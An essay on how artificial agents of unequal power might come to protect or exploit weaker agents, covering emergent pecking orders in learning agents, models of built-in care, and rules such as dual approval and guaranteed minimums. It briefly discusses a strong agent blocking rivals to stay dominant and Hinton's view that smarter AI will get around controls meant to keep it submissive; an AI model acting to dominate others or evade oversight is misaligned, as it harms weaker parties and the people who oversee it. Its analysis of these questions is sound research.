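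Suppose blue agents usually demand 70 from green agents, and green agents usually demand 30 from blue ones. A green agent that asks for 50 will get nothing, so it does better to ask for 30. A blue agent that asks for 50 gives up 20 points. No agent can gain by changing its own demand, so the arrangement can last even if no one designed it or believes that blues deserve more.

A hierarchy can start by chance. If every blue agent that a green agent remembers demanded either 50 or 70, the green should ask for 30 once more than two in five of them demanded 70, because a demand of 50 would then fail too often. Blues that meet enough of these cautious greens will find that asking for 70 works. For this to happen, the agents need only the tag, a memory of past demands and a wish for more points.

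A group can end up worse off simply because it is a minority. Justin Bruner has modelled this, and Cailin O'Connor discusses it at length in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). Suppose one agent in ten is green, the rest are blue, and agents meet at random. Nine in ten of a green agent's dealings are with blues, but only one in ten of a blue agent's dealings is with greens. Greens therefore learn to deal with blues about nine times as fast as blues learn to deal with greens.

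Fast learning can be a disadvantage. Suppose the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, all equally common at first. Asking for 40 always succeeds and earns 40. Asking for 50 succeeds two times in three and earns 33 on average, and asking for 60 succeeds one time in three and earns 20. The greens learn this first and lower their demands to 40. By the time the blues adjust, most of the greens they meet are asking for 40, so their best demand is 60. O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a biological model in which the slower-evolving of two species can do better.

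The effect depends on the amounts agents can demand, however. With Axtell's demands of 30, 50 and 70, asking for 50 does best at the start, earning 33 on average against 30 for the lowest demand, so fast learners would move towards an equal split. The models show that minorities can end up with less, not that they must, and that this can happen without anyone disliking them. Searching for prejudiced agents may therefore not reveal the cause.

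Power makes the tilt stronger. In the game where each side can demand 40, 50 or 60, if blues still get 45 points whenever a negotiation fails, their best opening move is to demand 60, which earns them 50 on average. They lose so little when a negotiation fails that they can hold out for more, and greens with nothing to fall back on learn to give way.

### Pecking orders among identical learners

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether learning agents would develop ranks without any group tags. They put six agents in a game they call Chicken Coop. The agents used the same learning method but had separate neural networks. In every round, the program paired them at random, and each agent chose to grab or to yield. If one grabbed and the other yielded, the grabber got 5 and the other lost 2. If both yielded, each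 got 0, and if both grabbed, each lost 10. Before choosing, an agent saw only its opponent's identity number.

The researchers trained 300 separate populations. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of grabbing was more than 55 percentage points higher when the two met. Pecking orders formed and then stayed stable, although the program did not include rank. The populations settled into 248 different orders, none of which appeared more than three times, so an agent's place seems to have been accidental.

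The orders were also strict rankings from top to bottom far more often than chance would predict. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 ways to decide who dominates whom, and only 720 of these, about 2%, are strict rankings. Of the 248 orders, 231 were strict rankings, and the other 17 contained a loop in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Winning against one opponent must have made an agent more likely to win against others. One plausible reason is that each agent used a single network for all its opponents, so learning to grab from one would make it readier to grab from the next.

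The bottom agent could not quickly improve its position. If it grabbed from an agent above it, both would usually lose 10 points, whereas it would lose only 2 by yielding. Grabbing persistently might work, because the agent above would also do better to yield to an opponent that always grabbed. But until that agent yielded, the bottom agent would lose an extra 8 points at every collision, and afterwards it would gain only 7 at each meeting.

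In another experiment, Rachum and colleagues tested whether a hierarchy could outlast its members. They replaced some agents in a settled population with untrained newcomers, each of which took the identity number of the agent it replaced. In groups of two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers ended up ranked among themselves much as their predecessors had been. The median share of newcomer pairs ranked in the same order as their predecessors was 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents treated each newcomer as they had treated the previous holder of its number, so a newcomer could inherit its predecessor's low rank.

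The gaps between dominant and subordinate agents shrank as the researchers replaced more of the identity numbers with random ones. This supports the idea that a pecking order requires agents to recognise one another. But protecting weaker agents by reputation requires recognition too, so hiding identities to prevent ranks from forming would also make it harder to remember who had behaved badly.

Rachum and colleagues compare their agents to animals and find similar patterns, such as which ranks tend to be tied. The comparison with mice is weak evidence, because they chose the learning rate that gave the closest match. They also cite experiments by Przepiorka and colleagues in which people of unequal ability formed hierarchies in a related game, whether or not they knew one another's abilities at the start. Those groups are more like a society of unequal agents than Rachum and colleagues'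 six identical learners are.

The researchers see hierarchy as useful, and their payoffs partly support this view. A pair earns the most, 3 points in total, when one agent grabs and the other yields, and a settled ranking produces this outcome at every meeting. The agents average 1.5 points each per meeting, but the top agent averages 5, and those below it average 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. The bottom two would be better off if everybody always yielded and got 0 points.

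Taking turns would produce the same total and share it equally. If two agents grabbed on alternate meetings, each would gain 5 in one meeting and lose 2 in the next, for an average of 1.5. But the agents could not have learned to take turns, because each saw only who its opponent was and couldn't tell whose turn it was. An agent could learn only how often to grab from each opponent.

This restriction makes equal treatment very expensive. If two agents both grab with probability $q$, each expects

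$$5q(1-q) - 2q(1-q) - 10q^2 = 3q - 13q^2$$

The best they can do is to grab about 12% of the time, which earns each of them about 0.17 points. They would not keep doing this, because an agent does better by always grabbing if its opponent grabs less than 5/13 of the time (about 38%), and by always yielding if its opponent grabs more often. Any small difference between the two therefore tends to grow until one always grabs and the other always yields.

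Rachum and colleagues show that hierarchy can arise among equals under very simple conditions. They don't show that learners choose hierarchy over turn-taking, because the game made turn-taking impossible. A memory of who won last time, a shared clock or a coin toss that both agents could see would make it possible. Memory wouldn't guarantee it, since the dominant agent does worse when agents take turns. Sebastian Grueneisen and Michael Tomasello (2017), whom the researchers cite, found that children in a repeated dilemma coordinated both by taking turns and by dominance. Language-model agents that keep records could do either, and repeating the experiment with agents that can see the last result would be informative.

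### Whether the strong might expect to become weak

The main reply to the hierarchy view doesn't rely on sympathy. Today's strongest agent may be tomorrow's weakest, so it has a selfish reason to support protections for the weak. Suppose that a norm takes 1 point from the strong agent at each dealing and gives the weak one 4. An agent that expects to be weak in a fraction $r$ of its dealings gains from the norm when

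$$4r > 1 - r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 0.2$$

It should support the norm if it expects to be weak more than a fifth of the time.

Few people can be confident that they will never depend on others. Nussbaum describes the independence many adults enjoy as a temporary phase between childhood and old age, often interrupted by illness or injury.

But agents that know their prospects will disagree about how much protection to support. One that expects to be weak in only 5% of its dealings would give up about 0.2 points when strong, not 1. Lawrence Becker's proposal for including disabled people in a social contract, an insurance scheme that offers a decent standard of care to anyone who needs it, has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that currently healthy people would not agree to pay the same premiums as people who already need care. Rawls could avoid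 this problem by supposing that people choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own prospects, but that doesn't describe an artificial agent that can look up its own test results.

There is also the question of who would make later strong agents keep the norm. An agent may sincerely support it while its rank is uncertain and then reach the top, where the norm costs it a point every time. In the simplest case, the other agent enforces it. Suppose that two agents go on meeting with probability $w$, and that before each further meeting there is a chance $s$ that they swap ranks. If the strong one ever refuses to pay, neither will protect the other again. Adding up the expected costs and benefits shows that the strong agent does better to keep paying when

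$$s \ge \frac{1-w}{3w}$$

With $w = 0.9$, a 4% chance of swapping ranks is enough to give the strong agent a reason to follow the norm, but with $w = 0.5$ the chance must be at least a third. If ranks never change, $s$ is zero and the strong agent has no reason to follow the norm, however sensible it looked beforehand.

The argument from uncertain rank therefore depends on how often ranks change. In Chicken Coop, ranks settled and then stayed fixed at the main learning rate. In preliminary runs with faster learning, Rachum and colleagues saw agents hold one rank for a while and then move to another. The argument would have some force in those faster-learning populations and very little in the settled ones.

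Self-interest gives a stronger agent even less reason to treat a weaker one well when new agents overtake old ones instead of swapping places with them. The newcomer never received the old agent's protection, so it has no favor to return. It has a selfish reason to treat the old agent well only if it expects to be overtaken in turn by an agent that will check how it behaved. That successor must expect the same of its own successor. If any agent in the chain believes that nobody will overtake it, it can drop the norm, and earlier agents that foresee this have less reason to keep it. Cooperation breaks down in a similar way between agents that know which meeting will be their last.

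A strong agent could also respond to the danger of becoming weak by blocking its rivals so that it stays strong. If that takes less effort than protecting the weak, self-interest favours it, and the argument would then give the agent a reason to dominate more.

The argument may apply better to the users of today's commercial agents than to the agents themselves. When a developer withdraws a model, the model stops trading rather than becoming a weak trader in the same market, but the person it represented may be back next month with a worse agent. Some people in Anthropic's *Project Deal* had both stronger and weaker agents. Such people have reason to want rules that protect whoever has the weaker agent, provided they notice the difference, which most of them didn't.

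Arguments by Nick Bostrom and Andrew Critch could apply even to an agent with no visible rivals. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that much more powerful beings may exist elsewhere, and that their preferences or agreements may amount to norms. People would then have prudential as well as moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that agents can reason about what others would accept without meeting them, and that respect for boundaries is probably among the norms they would share. Such a norm could cover an agent too weak to defend its own boundaries.

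Either argument protects the weak only if a strong agent believes that a stronger agent exists, that the stronger agent can find out or work out how the strong one behaves, and that it rewards kindness to the weak. The strong agent gives up 1 point for certain and receives 4 only if all three beliefs are true, so the chance that they all are must be above 25%. If it gives each a 60% chance and treats them as independent, the combined chance is about 22%, which is too low. It must also consider that the stronger agent might reward something else, such as efficiency or obedience to itself.

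## The view that care has to be built into the agents

Parents feed infants that can give them nothing in return, and people sometimes risk their lives for a drowning stranger. Repeated dealings among self-interested agents don't seem to produce this care for the helpless. It may have evolved in some animals for reasons that had little to do with bargaining, and people may have since extended it to strangers. Artificial agents have no such history, so on this view they will care for weaker agents only if somebody designs them to.

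### Where animals got it

The primatologist Frans de Waal traced empathy to parental care. In a 2008 review, he argued that mammal and bird parents that responded to their offspring's needs probably left more descendants than indifferent parents. He also argued that the more thoughtful kinds of empathy, such as taking another's perspective, build on an older, automatic reaction in which one animal's distress spreads to another.

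In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that early human mothers could not raise their slow-growing children alone, so grandmothers, siblings and others helped. Children who were good at reading these helpers and winning them over were more likely to survive, so natural selection favoured an interest in what other people think and feel.

In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argued that care for others evolved from the circuits that make hunger, cold and injury matter to every animal. In mammals, she argued, evolution extended these circuits so that an infant's distress also mattered to its mother, and attachment to mates, kin and friends grew out of this.

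Such help can spread among kin without repayment because it passes on genes they share with the helper. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours giving up $c$ to bring a relative a benefit $b$ when $rb > c$, where $r$ is how closely the two are related. For a mother and child, $r$ is one half, so a mother's help can spread whenever the child gains more than twice what she gives up. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* adds, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that genes spread locally, so a helpful animal mostly meets other helpful animals. The commenter doubts that this carries over to powerful AI, which will not have evolved among people.

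Language-model agents lack most of these conditions. Developers train one model and run many copies of it, so no agent starts out as a helpless infant in another's care. Engineers can restore a deleted agent from a saved file. In the energy economy of Hansen and colleagues, an agent could switch off without any loss to the model behind it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a program that must balance several bodily needs, and contrasts it with language models, which "lack existential stakes". Hamilton's rule does not extend to identical copies, though they might seem closer than any kin, because the rule works through reproduction and developers decide which agents to copy.

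The history shows one way in which care arose. It doesn't show that there is no other.

### Whether niceness could arise another way

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for playing nicely, probably won't come to value kindness for its own sake. He was answering people who hope it will. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, since people can often tell who really cares about them and prefer to deal with those who do.

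Soares replies that kindness won our ancestors allies and trust, but that there are other ways to get those. An agent could build a record of honesty, let others inspect its thinking, or merge with its allies. All of these look easier for software than for people, and an agent that can show a partner its code has less need for involuntary signs of trustworthiness, such as blushing.

Even an agent that adopted some of its partners' goals would have to settle many details, such as how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices and how it protects itself from fakers. Humans settled them in one way, and Soares thinks a very different mind would probably settle them in a way that people wouldn't recognise as nice. For example, power corrupts people, but it might corrupt an AI under different conditions that nobody had thought to watch for.

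His third argument is that empathy may depend on how a mind is built. People may understand others using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain could easily cause them some pain of their own, because both are in the same format. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might model people with separate machinery, and in either case the same training would not give it empathy.

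Finally, Soares expects a reflective AI to resolve inconsistencies in its own goals. If it notices that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, it could extend its niceness to distant people or stop being nice altogether.

Several replies to *Niceness is unnatural* accept that kindness won't appear by default but think Soares makes it sound too unlikely. One commenter would have called the essay "Niceness is contingent", because nice behaviour turns up often in nature. Another, who had reviewed work on a rival theory of how AI acquires values, says designers need only reproduce whatever in human minds produces kindness, without repeating evolution. This commenter also thinks some overlap between self and other is likely, because machine learning tends to take shortcuts, and modelling others with machinery an agent already has is a shortcut. The commenter adds that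 an agent that reflects on its altruism and approves of it should avoid changing itself in ways that would remove it, but agrees that getting an agent safely to that point is hard.

*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation (Wyrick, 2025), offers some evidence about the shortcut. Wyrick trained small neural networks to play Frog in a game where Frog and Toad lose energy as they cross rough ground. An animal that runs out of energy gets stuck and holds up the other, and either can give up 1 unit of energy to give the other 2. In one of the networks, four of the 17 units in the first layer became more active both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was. Wyrick compares them to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same.

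Nobody designed the network to use the same units for both animals, so the result gives the commenter some support. But the game represents distress in either animal by the number 9 and everything else the animals do by smaller numbers, so a unit that simply responded to larger numbers would look like a mirror unit.

The link between overlap and helping is weaker still. The four units mainly made Frog leap, which gets Frog itself across the rough ground. This is like the personal distress that makes someone leave the room instead of helping. Frog's helping ran through two other units, one of which took no input from the mirror units. Besides, the network helped because Wyrick wrote a rule that labelled helping as the best action in certain positions, and trained the network to reproduce those labels. The overlap was also strongest early in training and declined as the network kept improving.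 If that is typical, more capable agents may have less overlap.

Designers can also create the overlap deliberately. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a way of fine-tuning language models on pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, so that the two produce more similar activity inside the model. The researchers then tested how often the models deceived others. Less deception would not by itself show that a model cares about others, since an agent can be honest with a weaker partner and still give it nothing.

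The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a middle position. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, he finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, much as people are to animals. People put out seed for wild birds but also eat chickens, so how much a little niceness helps depends on what the AI would have to give up to act on it.

### Three formulas for care

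Designers who don't want to rely on luck can change what an agent tries to maximise. The simplest way is reward sharing, which adds a fraction $\theta$ of the partner's reward to the agent's own:

$$U_i = r_i + \theta r_j$$

Such an agent will give up $c$ to bring its partner $b$ whenever $\theta b > c$, even if the partner can never help in return. If the agent gives up 1 point to bring its partner 5, $\theta$ must be above 0.2. If it gives up 1 point to bring its partner 1,000, $\theta$ only has to be above 0.001. A slightly nice AI would therefore spare the weak when it gives up very little by doing so, but not when they hold something it badly wants.

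An agent that gives moderate weight to its partner's payoff can end up grabbing from partners that share and sharing with partners that grab. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose this weight, $\theta$, is 0.5. Against a partner that shares, sharing is worth 4.5 to the agent and grabbing is worth 5, so it grabs. Against a partner that grabs, sharing is worth 2.5 and grabbing 1.5, so it shares. Once $\theta$ passes two thirds, the agent shares with everyone, and a partner that always grabs can take 5 points from every meeting while leaving it with none. Agents that feel guilt whatever their partner does have the same weakness.

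The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Their agents dislike inequality:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\alpha$ is how much an agent minds being behind the others, and $\beta$ is how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that grabs from a sharer ends up 5 points ahead, so grabbing is worth $5 - 5\beta$. The agent prefers to share once $\beta$ reaches 0.4. Against a grabber it always grabs, because sharing would leave it with nothing and 5 points behind.

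| Agent | Partner that shares | Partner that grabs | Helpless partner (help takes 1, brings 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Grabs | Grabs | Never helps |
| Reward sharing | Shares if $\theta \ge 0.67$ | Shares if $\theta \ge 0.25$ | Helps if $\theta > 0.2$ |
| Inequality-averse | Shares if $\beta \ge 0.4$ | Grabs | Helps if $\beta > 0.17$ and it stays ahead |

Inequality aversion thus protects the agent from exploitation without making it abandon the helpless. But two inequality-averse agents that expect each other to grab will both grab. An agent that minds being behind may also be glad to see a richer one lose, even if nobody gains. And the formula penalizes only gaps between agents, so it gives no penalty when two agents are equally close to running out of energy.

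Edward Hughes and colleagues gave this kind of utility to learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In one game, apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river instead of picking. In another, agents that picked too many apples ruined the orchard for everybody. Because rewards came at different times, the agents compared running averages of their rewards. A dislike of being ahead helped in the river game by making agents more willing to do their share of the cleaning. In the orchard, it helped when agents disliked being behind, because they punished those that took too much.

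The third formula is the coupling that Yoshida and Man used in their food-sharing program. Since their agents earn reward by lowering their drive, which rises with hunger, the reward becomes, a constant aside,

$$r = \underbrace{\Delta D_{\text{own}}}_{\text{own relief}} + w\,\underbrace{\Delta D_{\text{partner}}}_{\text{partner's relief}}$$

where $\Delta D$ is the fall in drive. This has the same form as reward sharing, except that only relief from need counts as reward. The difference matters when the partner is greedy. An agent that shares the rewards of a hoarder will help it hoard without limit, but a coupled agent has no reason to feed a partner that has had enough.

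### What happened when agents shared a state

Yoshida and Man modelled their first environment on de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which only one of two monkeys separated by a mesh could reach the food. They trained four versions of the Possessor, the agent with the food, 20 times each: one with neither observation nor coupling, one with only observation, one with only coupling, and one with both. An episode ended when either agent had been hungry for ten consecutive steps, or after 2,000 steps. Only the two versions with coupling learned to prolong the episodes.

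Helping carried very little risk for the helper in this environment. A well-fed Possessor that passes the food runs a one-in-ten risk of a single hungry step, whereas the Partner it feeds will stay well fed for ten steps on average. If the Possessor can see when the Partner is hungry, it should therefore help at almost any weight above 0.01, and the researchers used 0.5.

In the second environment, helping took more effort. The Partner sat at the left end of a row of five positions, and the food was at the right. The Possessor had to walk to the food, pick it up, and either eat it or carry it back to the Partner. Each agent lost 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a meal. Drive was now the square of an agent's distance from its ideal energy level, so the same meal brought more relief to a hungrier agent. With $w = 0.5$, and ignoring the walk, the Possessor does better by giving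 away the next meal once the Partner's shortfall is about twice its own. Again, only coupled agents learned to help.

In the third environment, a two-dimensional field, either agent could become the helpless one. At each step, each had a 0.0005 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. In one run, a coupled agent fetched food for its stranded partner and got it moving again. Agents that only observed each other didn't learn to do this.

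The field is the best test of the three because a self-interested agent might have gained by helping, whereas in the other two the Partner had nothing to offer. But it is still a weak test of reciprocity. The learning method discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so an agent effectively looked about 100 steps ahead, and it had only about a 5% chance of an accident in that time. In the terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, future rounds carried very little weight. The result shows that observing need is not enough in such conditions, but reciprocity might still work between agents that expect to need each other soon.

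In the earlier experiments, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's true state, which real agents seldom have. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers produced from its energy level. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression. In the row of five positions, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor only observed, about 2,150 when it was coupled, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it did both. Coupled pairs lasted well over 1,000 steps on average even when the Possessor had never learned to read expressions, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

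This is close to the shared machinery that Soares described in people, and it has the limits he would expect. It works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way, so a Possessor could mistake a differently built Partner's hunger for contentment. It also depends on agents that can't lie, whose expressions follow automatically from their energy. A language-model agent can claim to be desperate when that benefits it, so a partner coupled to its claims would be easy to exploit. It would be safer to couple the partner to a meter that the agent can't alter.

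### What later experiments add

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison in a much smaller program, written by hand, in which every step can be inspected. The agent with the food starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The first agent chooses once whether to eat the food, pass it or do nothing, and it passes the food only if the coupling weight is above about 0.91.

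That is far from 0.01, because helping now leaves the helper with much less energy. The possessor finishes with 0.54 if it passes the food and 0.79 if it eats it. Passing raises the partner's final energy from 0.19 to 0.44, exactly as much as the possessor gives up. In a second task, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, past a hazard, to reach its partner. Without coupling, it fetched the food and ate it. When Sanyal switched off the coupling in an agent that had been helping, or gave it the wrong partner's energy level, the agent stopped helping.

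Sanyal also varied how much energy the agents used and how much they gained from food. In the easiest conditions, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the possessor to rescue its partner. In the two harder conditions, the possessor did not help at any weight tested, up to 1. So even an agent strongly coupled to a weaker one may let it starve.

Sanyal is careful about what the experiment shows. In this program, coupling is the only way the partner's state can affect the possessor's choice, so observation alone was bound to fail. The result is more useful as a check on how coupling works than as evidence that nothing else could work. Sanyal argues that coupling differs from a reward for the partner's welfare because the program scores only its own predicted state. But one of the quantities it scores is a measure of distress that already includes the partner's distress, so the difference is small.

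*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes agents that try to keep as many future actions open as they can. In a test with an agent and a pet, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move about more, even without an explicit goal of helping. It did so only when its model of the situation included the pet's states. Someone still had to decide that the pet's options would count along with the agent's own, and that decision plays much the same role as $\theta$ or $w$.

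Widening a weaker party's options is an appealing way to help because the helper doesn't need to know what that party wants. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter proposed it as a goal for AI for this reason. Another objected that the easiest way to give people more options might be to change them drastically, including their values. The first replied that a powerful AI would find it easier to upgrade itself, and the objector partly agreed. However, an agent may still change things that its designer left out of its goal, such as people's values.

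### Care for people and care for other agents

The best-known proposal for building in care is about making AI care for people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts". He thinks attempts to keep AI submissive will fail because much smarter systems will find ways around them (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*). A mother and her baby are, he said, the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expects most AIs with maternal instincts to keep them, because they would not want people to die (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). This is much the same answer the commenter gave Soares about reflection, and it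 too assumes that the instinct has already taken hold.

Real mothers are a less reassuring model than Hinton suggests. Hrdy's *Mother Nature* (1999) describes how mothers in many societies have neglected or abandoned infants when food or help was short. A designer who modeled agents on mothers would have to keep the agents' care from depending on such conditions.

Hinton's proposal doesn't cover how AIs should treat weaker AIs, and it could make things worse for them. An agent devoted to its own user has good reason to bargain hard with someone else's agent. In Anthropic's market, a more maternal Opus agent might have tried to pay even less for the broken bike. An agent that cared about everyone's users would also count the seller's loss, so it would have a reason to bargain less hard with a weaker agent even if it cared nothing for the agent itself. Whom an agent is designed to care about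 therefore matters as much as how strongly it cares, and a company that sells agents to customers may well include too few people.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, is looking for the mechanism that such an instinct would need. He thinks that people other than psychopaths have innate drives that produce social feelings, including kind ones. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) suggests that innate circuits might learn to predict a person's own bodily states from what the person is thinking about, so that thinking about someone else's pain can set off a faint version of the reaction to one's own. Yoshida and Man's Possessor, which learned to read its own state and then its Partner's, does something similar.

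In his reply to Soares, Byrnes said that copying these drives exactly into an AI would almost certainly be a very bad plan. The drives may depend on having a human body, or on growing up at human speed in a human family. He wants to understand them so that researchers can adapt them and eventually predict what an AI with given drives and a given upbringing would want. His aim is AI that treats people well. A drive that responded to signs of distress in general might extend to other agents, but it might also ignore an agent that has no face and reports its distress as a number in a log.

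Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), come closest to the historical argument. They warn that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and displaying the right response, which could produce machines that understand suffering but don't care about it. They propose making robots vulnerable, so that a robot first cares about harm to itself and then about harm to others. They too are mainly concerned with human welfare, but a vulnerable robot could be coupled to another robot as easily as to a person, which is in effect what Yoshida and Man tried in simulation.

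Making agents vulnerable without coupling them might do more harm than good, because agents with more to lose have more reason to take from others when supplies run short. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could starve, and they learned to look after themselves.

### Whether caring agents would last

Caring agents usually give up some of their own resources. Sanyal's possessor ended up with about a third less energy when it helped, and some donors in the energy economy gave so much that they switched themselves off. Suppose that caring agents earn 5% less than uncaring ones, and that users copy agents in proportion to what they earn. The ratio of caring to uncaring agents would then halve about every 14 rounds. Even if designers started with only caring agents, copies of a single uncaring newcomer would eventually outnumber them.

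A caring agent loses less if potential partners can recognise that it cares and prefer to deal with it. Robert Frank thought guilt helped honest people in this way. But a partner looks for an agent that cares about the partner itself. It has less reason to reward an agent for helping a third party that can do nothing for either of them, and may even prefer one that saves its resources for their joint business.

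How quickly uncaring agents would take over also depends on who chooses the agents and what they notice. Most people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's market didn't notice, so they would hardly have dropped an agent for giving away a few cents. But a company running millions of such deals would see the difference in its accounts.

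## The view that rules and divided power protect the weak better than feeling

Even if caring agents lasted, the agents that depended on them would not be secure. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a kind master still dominates his slave, because he could stop being kind whenever he liked. In *Just freedom*, an interview with Prospect, Pettit said that nobody can be free under another person's will, "even if that other person is really nice to you". The slave also has reason to flatter the master and stay out of his way, so the master can control much of the slave's life without giving an order. The slave lacks what Pettit calls "antipower", which *Digital Domination* (2025) explains as the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern one's life.

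In a hypothetical office building, a capable agent working for the owner divides 100 units of battery power a day among ten tenants. Each tenant has its own agent, which runs on a smaller model. One tenant, a bakery, gets 10 units. It needs 6 for its fridges and uses the other 4 for its ovens. The owner's agent can change any tenant's power budget at any time.

Suppose a unit of electricity is worth 3 points to the bakery, and the owner's agent counts the bakery's losses at half weight, as Yoshida and Man's Possessor counted its Partner's hunger. The agent will take a unit only if the owner gains more than 1.5 points. On most days the owner wouldn't gain that much, so the bakery keeps its power. On a hot day, a unit might be worth 2 points to the owner for cooling, and the agent will take it. A software update could also reduce the weight to zero overnight. Care makes the agent interfere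 less often, but the bakery still can't stop it.

A defender of care could reply that if nobody could change the weight, the agent could no longer interfere at will. This reply works better for software than for people, because nobody can lock a person's character. But the developer would have to show that the weight has the intended effect in every situation, and would probably want to keep the ability to retrain the agent, which would leave the bakery dependent on the developer's goodwill.

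### How people have restrained the powerful

Among apes, a few individuals dominate the many, but the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied both chimpanzees and people, thought that members of foraging bands act together to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". According to *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022), a popular account of his work, people tease someone who boasts or won't share until he stops. They may tell a proud hunter that his meat is worthless. If teasing fails, they shun him by acting as if he didn't exist, which almost always works.

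The band can restrain the hunter even if he never becomes modest. If everyone shuns him, he loses all their company and help at once, while each of them gives up little.

Other researchers attribute less of this equality to coalitions. Boehm (1993) describes Morton Fried's earlier theory that the demands of nomadic life kept hunting bands equal whatever people intended. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) proposes a range from weakly to strongly egalitarian societies. In weakly egalitarian societies, equality may result from people's freedom to change groups and everyone's access to what they need to make a living. Only strongly egalitarian societies add assertive enforcement and powerful norms of sharing. If that is right, the option to leave and a secure supply of resources can help maintain equality even without a coalition.

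The equality that early writers noticed in these bands was also mainly among adult men. A coalition may protect its own members without helping anyone else.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. Three of them apply most directly to agents with unequal power. Most people affected by a rule can help change it. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, so they have less reason to overlook a powerful user's violations. Penalties start small and increase depending on the seriousness and context of the offence, which keeps an honest mistake from ruining someone.

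Laboratory experiments support parts of this view. Ruan and Zhang (2026) report in *AgentCity* that groups sharing a resource in Ostrom's experiments reached 37% of the possible return without communication, and 97 to 100% when they communicated repeatedly and chose their own penalties. People also obeyed rules more when they had made them themselves than when someone else imposed identical ones.

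Ostrom's users were people, who may obey a rule partly because they would feel guilty about breaking it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, assume that artificial agents may have no reliable equivalent of guilt, so they want to rely entirely on formal penalties. Suppose an agent can gain 4 points by breaking a rule and has an even chance of getting caught. If guilt would take away 3 of those points, any penalty above 2 deters the agent, but without guilt the penalty has to be above 8.

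Their design tracks each agent's standing in a public "governance graph", a diagram of the possible standings and what moves an agent between them. An agent can go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and it can earn its way back from each penalty. A system with suspension as its only penalty would punish a slip as harshly as a fraud. But a fine that the owner's agent would hardly notice could close the bakery, so fines may have to rise with the offender's resources.

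Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than feelings. An inspector who wants to be sure that 1,000 agents will behave well together might have to examine each agent and all 499,500 pairs. The same graph of rules applies to every agent, so the inspector has to verify it only once, although somebody must still monitor each agent. This assumes that the graph covers every important kind of abuse, but a more capable agent may find one that nobody listed.

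### Six requirements for agents of unequal power

The coalitions Boehm described and Ostrom's principles suggest six requirements for a society of artificial agents, each of which would change the bakery's position differently.

The first protection is a limit on what one agent may do alone. The owner's agent could be free to take one unit of a resource from any tenant, but need approval from a second agent, appointed by the tenants, to take more. The limit has to cover the total taken over time, such as one unit a month, or the owner's agent could take one unit a day until nothing was left. The two agents should also run on different models. If each wrongly approves one bad cut in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one bad cut in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and nearly one in ten could get through.

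A guaranteed minimum of resources would keep the bakery's fridges running. Software outside the control of the owner's agent would automatically deliver six units to each of the ten tenants, or 60 in total, and the agent would distribute the remaining 40 as it sees fit. Even if the agent never cuts anyone's supply, it could threaten the bakery with the loss of only 4 units instead of 10, so the bakery would have less reason to give in to its other demands. The rule also has to cover what happens if the battery holds only 50 units, or the owner's agent would decide whose fridges fail.

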